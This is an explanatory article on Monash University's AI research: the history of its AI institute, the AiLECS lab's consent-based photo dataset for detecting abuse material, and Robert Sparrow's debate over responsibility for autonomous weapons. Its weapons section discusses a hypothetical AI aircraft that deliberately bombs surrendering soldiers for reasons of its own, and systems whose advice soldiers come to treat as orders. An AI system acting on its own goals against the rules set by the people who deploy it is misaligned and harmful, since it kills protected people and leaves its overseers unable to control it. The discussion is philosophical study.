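# Monash University research on AI ethics, autonomous weapons and trustworthy AI

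## AI research at Monash and its institute for AI for social good

Monash University is a public university in Melbourne, Australia. Three separate bodies of work there, each with its own vocabulary, deal with the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Robert Sparrow writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The Monash AI Institute, a university-wide institute founded as the Monash Data Futures Institute, set out to promote AI for social good, which means using AI to benefit the public in areas such as health, climate and government policy. Computer scientists at the university also study how to make machine learning trustworthy.

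An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. One example is a drone that searches an area alone and attacks whatever its software classes as a tank. A drone whose remote pilot picks every target does not qualify.

The rules of conduct in war (in Latin, *jus in bello*) are the part of just war theory that governs who may be attacked and by what means, whatever the reasons for which the war began. Three of them matter most for autonomous weapons:

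- distinction: soldiers may attack enemy combatants and military objects, but may not aim at civilians;
- proportionality: an attack must not cause harm to civilians that is excessive for the military advantage expected from it;
- protection of people out of the fight: soldiers may not attack an enemy who has surrendered, or whose wounds leave him unable to fight.

Applying these rules takes judgement about particular people in particular places, and Sparrow's work concerns what happens when a machine takes over that judgement.

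Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A programmer supplies many labelled pictures of cats and dogs, for instance, instead of writing rules for telling them apart, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit the labels. A model that is accurate on average can still fail badly, for example on one group of people or on a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Trustworthy machine learning is research on making models safe, robust, fair, private or explainable as well as accurate.

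### The plan and the launch

Jon Whittle, then dean of the Faculty of Information Technology, announced the institute at the university's Global Leaders' Summit in 2018. According to *Understanding AI*, an article in the university's online magazine, Monash Lens, he planned new programmes that would train data scientists in fields such as engineering, law and the arts as well as in programming. He also planned an "industry engagement centre", which would take problems from companies and put together teams to work on those that AI might solve. Whittle saw an opening in AI ethics too, which he called "a space that hasn't been claimed yet across the world".

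The institute existed by May 2020, when CSIRO (2020), Australia's national science agency, hired Whittle to run its data science arm and described him as the institute's founding co-director. The other director was Jordan Nash, the dean of science. An undated early account, Monash University's *Monash takes the lead in using AI for social good*, lists three areas of work: governance and policy, health sciences, and sustainable development. It also promises a leading role in writing ethical and regulatory guidelines for AI, and its main concerns are data privacy, bias and discrimination. It gives no launch date and names no donors. The account is an appeal for partners and refers interested readers to the university's Donor Relations team.

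According to the same account, the institute had academics from all ten faculties and oversaw more than 200 projects "using IT for social good". Only some of these projects used AI, and many had probably begun before the institute did, since Monash described it at that point as both in its early stages and a home for existing activities. Monash's examples were satellites that classify land use, which could help the United Nations (UN) track its development goals, and machine learning in the search for non-drug treatments for epilepsy.

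*Monash University Using AI For Good* (2020), an article from the Australian Computer Society, describes two more early projects. Wray Buntine, a professor of data science at Monash, was leading work on a national system for monitoring suicide and a tool to reduce hospital readmissions. The hospital tool would estimate the risk of sending a patient home and what monitoring the patient would need there, and a doctor would make the decision. Both projects were unfinished at the time. Buntine said he liked such work because it seldom involves proprietary systems or data, so partners share their technology more readily.

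Whittle left in July 2020. Joanna Batstone became director and held the post until 2025. She had spent three decades at IBM in technical and executive roles, according to *Professor Joanna Batstone FTSE*, a profile by the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE). Monash and ATSE both describe her as the institute's first director, although the two deans had directed it jointly before her.

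### How the institute worked

The institute's researchers held their posts in the faculties, so it steered research mainly by funding projects that involved more than one faculty. In one round, it and a sister body, the Monash Sustainable Development Institute, supported a pool of A$1.5 million. According to Monash University's *$1.5m for interdisciplinary researchers in AI, data and sustainability*, the pool was split into six major grants and eight smaller "seed" grants, which pay for early work that might attract larger outside funding. More than 80 researchers applied for the 14 grants, and every winning project involved at least two faculties or institutes. The major grants supported research on subjects including deepfake abuse, drug design against resistant bacteria, the prediction of complications in hospital patients, and how species respond to global change. A seed grant supported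 flood prediction on the Citarum River in Indonesia.

Later rounds followed the same pattern. According to Science & Technology Australia, which represents scientists and technologists, the institute's seed grants and doctoral scholarships supported more than 40 projects with partners in Australia and abroad. Some had a second funder. *ETLab members receive a MDFI SEED grant for 'Digital Future Schools'*, published by Monash University, records that the institute and Monash Tech School jointly funded a project in which young people imagined the energy demands of a world full of AI. Padmanabhan's *Data Science and AI platform*, a presentation published by the University of Melbourne, lists social good as an aim alongside raising Monash's research profile and coordinating bids for large grants.

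The institute used the UN Sustainable Development Goals to describe work on subjects as different as epilepsy and land use in common terms. UN member states adopted the 17 goals in 2015, with detailed targets under each. They include good health, quality education and climate action. The goals give a university a ready list of problems, described in terms that governments and aid agencies already use. But a project can belong under the health goal without improving anyone's health, and only a separate measurement would show whether it did.

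In support of the goals, Batstone also led a Monash group to the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2023. The International Telecommunication Union runs the summit with 40 partner UN agencies. In Monash University's *Monash at the UN's AI for Good global summit*, she called Monash the only Australian organisation and the only university presence there. The group included specialists in law, design and human-centred computing, and Batstone highlighted research that included estimates of the harm to health from bushfire smoke and studies of robots in public spaces. The institute was also a gold sponsor, alongside Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and ZTE, so it had paid for part of its prominence at the event. Pizzuto interviewed Batstone at the summit for *We need to think about safe and fair and ethical AI*, in which she argued that the people who build AI should resemble the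 community they serve, and pointed to the shortage of women in the field.

### The AI and policy programme

The institute's most concrete work on governance was a programme to build AI tools for public officials. The programme's partners were the Monash Sustainable Development Institute, the IT faculty, the Data Futures Institute and a governance initiative involving the Faculty of Arts. Monash University's *AI for better governance* starts from the familiar complaint that collecting public statistics by hand is slow and very expensive, so ministers and councils often base decisions on figures that are old, incomplete or for the wrong area.

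The programme was meant to produce monitoring and forecasts for public decision-makers from economic, social and environmental data, sorted under the Sustainable Development Goals. Its tools would fill gaps in the data, shorten the delay between collection and use, and convert figures from one scale or region to another. A local council, for example, might get an estimate for its own district from statewide data. Social researchers would study how officials work so that the tools suited them, and for this the team planned an online survey, interviews and a workshop where officials could try prototypes. The long-term aim was to cover every area of policy, in Australia and elsewhere.

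Monash names no dataset in this description and reports no forecast that anyone has checked against events. The description is a plan, and it does not show whether an official with better figures would decide differently, which is the hardest step. Rob Raven, a professor of sustainability transitions and one of the programme's leaders, also won one of the six major grants, for monitoring the Sustainable Development Goals with AI. The grant and the programme overlap in leadership and subject, but Monash does not state that the grant paid for the programme.

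On 1 January 2026 the Sustainable Development Institute, one of the programme's institutional homes, stopped being a standalone institute. Monash moved the institute's programmes and centres into the faculties or the portfolio of the deputy vice-chancellor for research and enterprise. According to Monash University's *Monash strengthens sustainability and climate change research and education across the University*, the change involved no job losses. The university also promised A$1 million over five years for sustainability and climate research, including a new network that Raven would help to lead in 2026. Monash did not mention the AI and policy programme in that announcement, and the programme's web page still listed the old partners under their old names. The work may continue through Raven's new role, but neither source makes clear whether the programme survived the move or who now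 runs it.

### Projects with published results

Neil Selwyn, a professor of education, won a seed grant from the institute to study what Australians think of AI, and Selwyn, Gallo Cordoba and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the institute's funding in the resulting report. *AI for social good?* (Selwyn and colleagues, 2020) gives the survey's design along with the data. A research company asked 2,019 adults from an online panel 73 questions between 1 and 24 April 2020. The sample broadly matched the population in gender, region and socioeconomic status, but not in age, so anyone using the data has to weight the answers by age group.

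Monash University's *Aussies supportive, but sketchy, about role of AI in society* reports that about 63 per cent of respondents supported the development of AI and 12 per cent opposed it. It also reports that 69.4 per cent expected AI to do more social good than harm, and 87.3 per cent wanted a new regulator. Nearly 90 per cent had heard of AI, but only a quarter claimed to know a fair bit or a lot about it. Respondents also supported regulation of lethal autonomous weapons, although Selwyn thought search engines and fake news were more immediate concerns.

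The team adapted some of its questions from an earlier American survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which found that 41 per cent of Americans supported the development of AI. The results can be compared, but the surveys took place at different times, and the Australian one is now old. It was conducted in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. It is sound evidence of Australian attitudes to AI for social good at that time, but it could not show whether any of the institute's projects had benefited society.

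The AI for Law Enforcement and Community Safety (AiLECS) lab, which is outside the institute, is a more direct test of ethical practice. It is a joint venture of Monash and the Australian Federal Police (AFP) within the IT faculty. It began in 2019, and Monash University's *(AILECS) Lab* records A$360,000 of police funding for its first three years. The lab later grew into a larger centre under a four-year programme, with money from confiscated criminal assets and the university, according to Monash University's *Monash and AFP launch AI research centre for safer communities*.

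Much of the lab's work concerns software that detects child sexual abuse material on seized devices, so that officers have to view less of it. Rolan and Lewis (2024), in *The perpetual twilight of records*, give three reasons not to train such software on the abuse material itself. Doing so risks ignoring the victims' consent. The law in many places, including Australia, forbids sharing the material outside law enforcement. Seized collections may also cover some ages and ethnic groups poorly. The lab therefore wants two substitute collections, one of ordinary pictures of children and one of consensual adult pornography. Software trained on both could flag files that seem to contain both a child and sexual content. Police would probably still need real abuse material for the final tests.

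Ordinary photographs of children also raise a consent problem. Rolan and Lewis found that university researchers in Spain and Ireland had built large collections from the open web without consent. Their project, My Pictures Matter, asks adults to donate pictures of themselves as children, so that the person in the picture gives consent. It began in 2022 with a target of 100,000 images, according to Information Age's *AFP wants your childhood happy snaps*. That article describes a different hypothesis, that software could learn what a safe childhood photograph looks like and flag whatever departs from it. This looks harder to achieve, since a picture can differ from a family snapshot in many innocent ways.

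The project's rules require consent to be free, informed, specific to one purpose and given before any use. Contributors can withdraw it later, even for a single picture. The only contact detail the lab keeps is an email address. Monash owns the collection. A police employee who works in the lab may use the pictures for the lab's research but not in police operations, and the permission excludes facial recognition.

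Rolan and Lewis are frank about where this strains:

- The lab cannot check a contributor's word that other people in a picture have agreed.
- A contributor whose email address lapses becomes hard to ask again.
- Volunteers are unlikely to mirror the population.
- Careful explanations of consent are tiring to read and work against a campaign that needs to spread quickly.
- Researchers need a stable dataset to repeat an experiment, while contributors need to be able to leave it.

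The evidence that the system works is a single case in which the lab deleted one picture, because the contributor had wrongly believed that someone else in it consented, and left the rest of the submission intact. Rolan and Lewis report neither the number of photographs collected nor the accuracy of any detector trained on them. The project has shown that researchers can build and run a revocable consent process, but it is still unknown whether the process can supply enough pictures for a useful detector.

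The lab's later tool, Silverer, is at a similar stage. It adds a faint pattern to a photograph before the owner posts it, so that an image generator trained on the photograph learns the pattern instead of the person. The AFP described early results as promising but gave no test figures. AFP Commander Rob Nelson compared the method to speed bumps and expected offenders to find ways around it.

### From Data Futures Institute to AI Institute

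In 2025 the Data Futures Institute became the Monash AI Institute, and Shonali Krishnaswamy replaced Batstone as director. Krishnaswamy had co-founded AiDA Technologies, a Singapore company whose software processes health insurance claims and looks for fraud. She had also led a team of 70 data scientists and engineers at a Singapore government research institute. According to Monash University's *Monash Faculty of Information Technology welcomes inaugural Associate Dean (Innovation)*, she also became the IT faculty's first associate dean for innovation, a post that includes turning research into commercial products.

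The institute's stated purposes also changed. Under Batstone, it aimed to foster international and interdisciplinary work on "applications of AI and data science for good", in wording published by Science & Technology Australia, and named health, sustainable development and governance as its fields. The present Monash AI Institute groups its purposes under research, industry, training and entrepreneurship. These are kinds of activity rather than problems to work on, and any of them could equally serve a hospital or an insurer. The phrase "social good" does not appear in the new statement, though Monash used it to describe the institute when announcing Krishnaswamy's appointment.

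The institute has changed less than the two statements suggest. Whittle's 2018 plan already included training and an industry centre, and the old institute presented itself to companies, governments and charities as an "access point" to the university's researchers, according to CSIRO's directory entry *Monash Data Futures Institute*. The institute still addresses ethics, and now offers to help organisations adopt AI "responsibly and effectively", according to the National AI Centre's *Monash AI Institute*, an entry in an Australian government directory. This is narrower than the early promise to lead the writing of ethical and regulatory guidelines, because it concerns how clients use AI rather than what rules everyone should follow. The clearest addition is entrepreneurship. The institute describes its web page as a work in progress, so the wording may change again.

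Monash's wider AI research has also moved towards building large models. In October 2026 its researchers joined Project Tapestry, an international effort to develop frontier AI models, according to India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026). The institute's best-documented recent project is a training programme called Future Frontier. In June 2026 the institute and Illume Ventures, a start-up adviser, received A$400,000 for it from the Victorian state government, according to Lab Online's *AI and deep-tech research program receives $400K grant* (2026). Over two years they will run four ten-week courses for at least 80 researchers and founders, on subjects such as finding customers, protecting intellectual property and preparing to meet investors.

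## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime

Robert Sparrow is a professor of philosophy at Monash who works on the ethics of new technologies, including robots, gene editing and medical AI. He was a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

Sparrow's best-known argument about weapons is in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), written when the US Army hoped to have a largely robotic force ready by 2012. He asked whom to hold responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He concluded that there may be no one, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

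Sparrow's argument is about future weapons that would choose targets for reasons of their own and revise their aims and beliefs as they learned from experience. It does not cover "fire and forget" missiles, which pursue their targets without further instructions. He thought these raise the same questions as any other long-range weapon.

### Why someone must be responsible

Sparrow starts from the condition that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths in it. This responsibility requires more than having caused a death. He supports the condition in two ways.

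The first comes from Immanuel Kant's ethics, which requires respect for every person. Sparrow compares killing an enemy when no one will answer for the decision to treating him like vermin. The dead soldier's family is also entitled to know who was responsible for his death and why he was killed.

The second is that no court can prosecute a war crime if no one can identify the person responsible, and Sparrow expects that armies would then fight with much less restraint. The rules of conduct in war also need someone to apply to, since a rule against attacking civilians has little force if no one can be said to have broken it.

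Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that some deaths are no one's fault. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person. He sees the same problem in anti-personnel mines, because no one decides which passer-by will die.

### The bombing of surrendering soldiers

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine knew what it was doing. It also had a reason, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners or to frighten other enemy troops, but not one that could justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

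The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns can make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after growing up and leaving home.

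The military prefers to hold the commanding officer responsible. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts that the same reasoning applies to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than shells, so autonomy must be something other than unpredictability. For Sparrow, an autonomous weapon is new because it chooses its own targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but do not determine it. He therefore thinks that blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous, and at some point is not fair at all.

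The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible implies that punishment could be appropriate, so Sparrow asks what punishing a machine would involve. Its owners could restrain it, destroy it or, if it were paid, withhold its wages. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously. If it later turned out to be innocent, for example, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person. Its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war in place of people.

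In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to give another reason to rule out the machine. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. Further treatment would probably save the father, but with a reduced quality of life, and the father's organs could save three other people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Brian, by contrast, uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage.

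Brian has done nothing foolish, because a sum has the same answer whoever does it. Adam has tried to hand over a decision that remains his, and any remorse he feels later will be about his own choice. Sparrow concludes that a moral decision has to belong to a particular person who can feel remorse for it. He doubts that a machine could ever feel remorse, since no amount of output would show whether its apparent remorse was real. This argument depends on a demanding and disputed view of ethics, but the critics discussed below do not need to reject it, because they look for the responsible party among humans.

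### Child soldiers and the final dilemma

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to show that a machine can be autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not enough to bear responsibility itself. A child soldier makes real choices, so the adult who gives the orders does not fully control what happens. But the child does not understand the moral meaning of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to reach this middle position and stay there for the foreseeable future.

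An army could make a rule that the officer is always responsible, but the officer might then go to prison for something he or she could not control. Sparrow's final dilemma is that using the weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill, if no one answers for their deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for them.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call the responsibility gap the most important argument against killer robots, but think that the case of child soldiers counts against it. They agree that children can create such a gap in civilian life, and give the example of the British toddler James Bulger, who was murdered by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for it.

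Simpson and Müller argue that war is different because adults arm the children and send them to fight. Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and used them as soldiers. He and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, an adult who lets a learner drive unsupervised is negligent, even if the learner has some skill. Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to those who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon, who usually include senior officers and politicians.

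This is convincing about Kony, who intended unjust killings, but less so about an officer who uses a weapon that has passed every test and generally behaves better than human troops. Sending that weapon into battle is not obviously negligent, so negligence alone does not establish who should be held responsible when it kills unjustly.

### Setting an acceptable error rate

Simpson and Müller deal with well-tested weapons separately and treat them like other engineered products. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a product should be, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk of failure.

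Suppose a bridge has a posted weight limit of five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be no one's fault, because the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

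For an autonomous weapon, regulators would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it and commanders would keep to the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some civilians might still die even if everyone did their job. Simpson and Müller therefore accept what they call a "blameworthiness gap", but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use. For them, the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

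They set two conditions. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes autonomous weapons than from an all-human force, and that risk must also be as low as the technology allows.

A lower total number of deaths is not enough, as their example of 20 million people at risk shows:

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
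| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people made worse off | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | No risk for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Simpson and Müller object to the third policy because, although it saves more lives than an equal reduction, it makes one million people five times less safe than they were. They compare autonomous weapons that meet their conditions to the fourth policy. The side with the weapons removes the risk to its own soldiers, and civilians on the other side are also safer than before, though not as safe as those soldiers.

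Simpson and Müller note that experts disagree about whether any weapon meets the first condition, which is a question of fact. They expect weapons to be most likely to meet it where there are few civilians, such as in the air, underwater and in space. A regulator would also have to count the risk to soldiers who have surrendered, the victims in Sparrow's example.

The larger difficulty is that Sparrow's aircraft chose to bomb the soldiers and did not malfunction. Simpson and Müller apply the tolerance level to less autonomous machines, which cannot revise the goals their programmers set. Their account works well for weapons that fail as bridges and drugs do. For a machine that sets its own goals, they have to rely on the argument about negligence.

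### What the officer controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, challenges the claim that the officer lacks control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order that the person can give such that:

- if the person gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the person did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

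The officer does not control a particular bombing in this sense, because the same order might have led to a patrol in which nothing happened. But the officer does control whether people in the area face the risk of such a bombing, because the risk arises only if the weapon is sent. Himmelreich argues that this control is enough to help make the officer responsible, provided that he or she had a real choice about using the weapon. Responsibility in his sense may mean a duty to explain what happened and perhaps to apologise, rather than full blame.

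Himmelreich opens with a drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, an easier case than Sparrow's. Mistakes are a known risk of any weapon, while an officer might have had no reason to expect a deliberate atrocity. But if armies knew that a type of weapon sometimes acted on its own reasons, an officer who used it would be accepting that risk too.

A defender of Sparrow could reply that an officer who sends out human soldiers also takes a risk, but is not guilty of murder whenever one of them disobeys orders and kills a prisoner. In that case, however, the soldier can be blamed. The dispute is whether the officer bears more responsibility when the subordinate is a machine that cannot be blamed. US Army policy, which Himmelreich quotes, already makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", but having such a rule does not show that it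 is fair.

Sparrow later conceded part of the point. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he called the responsibility argument controversial and suspected that it depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than the one he was then using, which required only that a weapon choose its own targets and that some uncertainty remain about what it would attack, even when it worked perfectly. He thought at least some weapons then in development would probably have no agency and would simply carry out their commanders' intentions.

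Sparrow goes further in his 2021 paper, writing that if people use AI in situations that may raise ethical questions they cannot anticipate, its designers, its users or both "will become responsible" for whatever it does. This is hard to reconcile with his 2007 claim that blaming them would be unfair.

The weakest step in the argument is therefore the claim that the commanding officer cannot fairly be held responsible. It requires a machine autonomous enough that its choices are no longer the officer's doing, but not autonomous enough to be responsible for them itself. Ordinary autonomous weapons do not clearly fit that description. An officer who knows the risks and could have used another weapon can fairly be held responsible for choosing this one. Some unfairness may remain, because the officer has at worst been reckless, while the victims' families may want someone convicted of deliberate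 killing.

### Responsibility of groups and states

Other critics look beyond the individual officer. Michael Robillard argues in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) that there are no killer robots, "just us". Seumas Miller responds to the responsibility gap with an account of collective responsibility. This suits the way armies acquire weapons, since engineers, testers, lawyers, ministers and officers may each contribute a little to the same death.

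In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller expects these weapons to make it easier to hold humans accountable for war crimes. That could happen if, for example, a weapon kept a reliable record of its orders and sensor data, which human soldiers rarely do. But the record would not help much if no one could use it to work out why the weapon attacked.

States can also accept responsibility. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the international consensus does not extend beyond this principle. A state can pay compensation and explain its decisions to a victim's family, which would meet part of Sparrow's condition. But it cannot be imprisoned,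 and a court that wants to try a person still has to choose one from the group.

### When a human approves the strike

A simpler solution is to require a human to approve every attack. The manager of the US Army's robotics programme assured Sparrow in 2002 that this would happen. Sparrow agreed that it would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but gave three reasons to think that it would not last:

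- Speed: in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, there will be less time to make a decision than a human needs to make it.
- Communications: an enemy can jam or destroy the link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that can work without the link is more likely to survive.
- Competition: weapons that wait for approval will tend to lose to weapons that do not, so once one country removes the human, others will have a strong incentive to follow.

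He also argued that the problem can arise even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may rely on a display where AI marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the AI marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy and the pilot shoots it down, it is not clear that the pilot is responsible for the error.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre used the centaur, which has a human head and a horse's body, as an image of teams in which people direct machines. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many teams to be more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body, with machines directing people. They argue that AI is already good at sorting information and setting priorities, while robots still struggle with mud, stairs and loading ammunition, so it may be easier to automate the commander than the soldier. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells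 people which goods to fetch and where to find them.

This could happen without an army formally putting AI in command. Sparrow and Henschke point to a US Army headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and to the army's interest in adding AI that detects targets and helps plan missions. People tend to trust a computer too much once it has proved generally reliable, which researchers call automation bias. A soldier who overruled a usually correct system could also endanger the rest of the unit. Over time, soldiers could come to treat the system's advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this may already be happening with some automated guns that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, even where a human has to authorise firing, but they offer no figures on how often operators overrule these systems.

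The arrangement also has ethical advantages, since it could reduce deaths from friendly fire and protect soldiers by finding threats sooner. Sparrow and Henschke feel that something is wrong with a machine sending people to their deaths, but admit that the objection is hard to state, because human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end. When a machine's decision gets soldiers killed, they expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible, whether or not that person is morally responsible. Sparrow had called a similar solution unfair in 2007.

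Recent work focuses more on these mixed arrangements. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons, accepts that humans will always have a role in them. However, it argues that this role will change, which will probably make war less humane.

Assaad, Dorsey and Renic raise a similar concern in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, their introduction to a special issue of the Australian Army Journal. AI can affect which options commanders see, how those options are presented and how long they have to choose. The editors ask whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". The issue's contributors look for safeguards at every stage, from design and purchasing to testing, legal review and use. Such safeguards would give more people defined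 duties, which makes negligence easier to identify, but they would not necessarily give the person who approves a strike more time to think.

Some writers believe the original problem is still open. The Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) finds no clear indication of who is responsible when meaningful human control is absent. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that years of scholarship have not closed this gap in responsibility, partly because attention has moved to whether systems comply with the law. She sees responsibility as a relationship in which people answer to those their actions affect.

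Schwarz's view supports Sparrow's premise more than his conclusion about the officer. Sparrow held that a dead soldier's family should be able to learn who was responsible for the death and why it happened. A law can assign responsibility to the officer who approved the strike. But if that officer had a few seconds to accept a recommendation from a system he or she could not question, the family may never get a proper explanation.

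## Respect for the enemy and the case for banning autonomous weapons

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons would be wrong even if an officer could fairly be held responsible for everything the weapons did. He spends much of the paper examining the best ethical case for them, and he accepts part of it.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who helps develop autonomous weapons, argues that robots could one day obey the rules of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers could make it wait until it was more certain of a target, even at the risk of its own destruction. It would not act out of fear or anger. It could also have better sensors and combine information from many sources quickly. Arkin cites the attitudes and behaviour of US soldiers in Iraq, and Sparrow agrees that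 people are quite bad at behaving ethically in war.

Sparrow's main objection is that the rules of war depend on context. A machine that looks for rifles has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even if it can, the person holding the rifle may not be fighting, since in many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Similarly, children sometimes climb on old tanks in playgrounds. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the number of civilian deaths an attack can justify depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it and whether a later chance is likely. Sparrow thought such judgements would require human-level general intelligence.

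Software now identifies objects and interprets scenes far better than it did in 2016, so this part of his argument is the most dated. But a weapon would also have to cope with smoke, speed and an enemy trying to deceive it.

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software in the weapon that checks each planned attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks any attack that breaks them. Sparrow replies that the governor would not help if the weapon had already mistaken an umbrella for a rifle. He also objects that it treats ethics as a list of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. For Sparrow, ethics is about meaning. Judging whether a killing is murder requires understanding ideas such as intention, rights and justice, and no set of rules captures why murder is a great evil.

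A defender of the governor could accept this last point, because a soldier who has surrendered survives if the weapon holds its fire, whether or not it understands why. Sparrow's point about meaning is a good reason to doubt that a robot can be ethical, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can obey the rules.

Arkin also suggests that an operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Others propose that the robot ask for help with hard cases. Sparrow answers that a robot that can't be trusted to judge a case can't be relied on to notice that the case is hard. Designers could make the robot err on the side of asking, but it would then have the same drawbacks as any weapon that waits for human approval.

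Sparrow finds two of Arkin's other replies more convincing. One is that the task is much easier where there are few civilians, the point Simpson and Müller make about underwater combat. It is also easier when the targets are machines, because tanks and, to a lesser extent, warships have distinctive shapes, radar signatures and heat signatures. Confining the weapon to a defined area, or "kill box", reduces the risk further. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, and that in such settings they might be more reliable than people.

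Arkin also replies that a weapon only has to do better than soldiers. Sparrow thinks this may be the wrong standard. No soldier could excuse deliberately killing two civilians for every ten enemy fighters by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers can choose not to kill civilians, so it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance from them, even if they seldom achieve it. In Sparrow's view, comparing casualty rates settles the matter only for someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

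However, his example concerns deliberate or negligent killing, and a killing caused by a machine's mistake may be neither. Arkin's comparison still matters because whether an officer was negligent in launching the weapon depends partly on how often it makes mistakes compared with the alternatives.

Some defenders add that civilians may prefer these weapons. Brian Williams argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on al-Qaeda to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow regards such consent as coerced, because these civilians probably did nothing to cause the conflict and can only choose which force will endanger them.

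### Recognising surrender

A weapon that can identify a warship may still fail to detect that the crew has surrendered. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why recognising surrender is difficult for a machine. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, and they intend to make this so clear that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, so the weapon has to recognise an intention as well as a gesture. It also has to recognise pretence, because if it spares everyone who signals surrender, enemy troops can signal whenever it comes near and resume fighting once it has gone.

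Sparrow describes three standards that a weapon might have to meet:

- the actual record of soldiers, some of whom are careless or do not check;
- the conduct that armies can reasonably expect of soldiers, which is to make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered;
- near-perfect accuracy, because people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all.

He does not choose between them, but he says that anyone who bases the rules of war on duties to individuals should demand at least the effort that armies can reasonably expect of soldiers.

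There are ways to reduce the problem. John Canning, an influential figure in the early US debate, proposed weapons that would attack only unmanned systems, units that were firing, or the enemy's equipment rather than its troops. But troops could escape such a weapon by ceasing fire when it approached, and a shot that disables a tank's gun may also kill the crew. Armies could instead carry radio beacons that signal surrender. Ships and tanks might carry them, but insurgents probably would not, and a soldier who lost his beacon might have no way to surrender to a machine.

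Sparrow prefers to limit autonomous weapons to settings where signals of surrender are simple or the question of surrender does not arise. A tank crew surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender.

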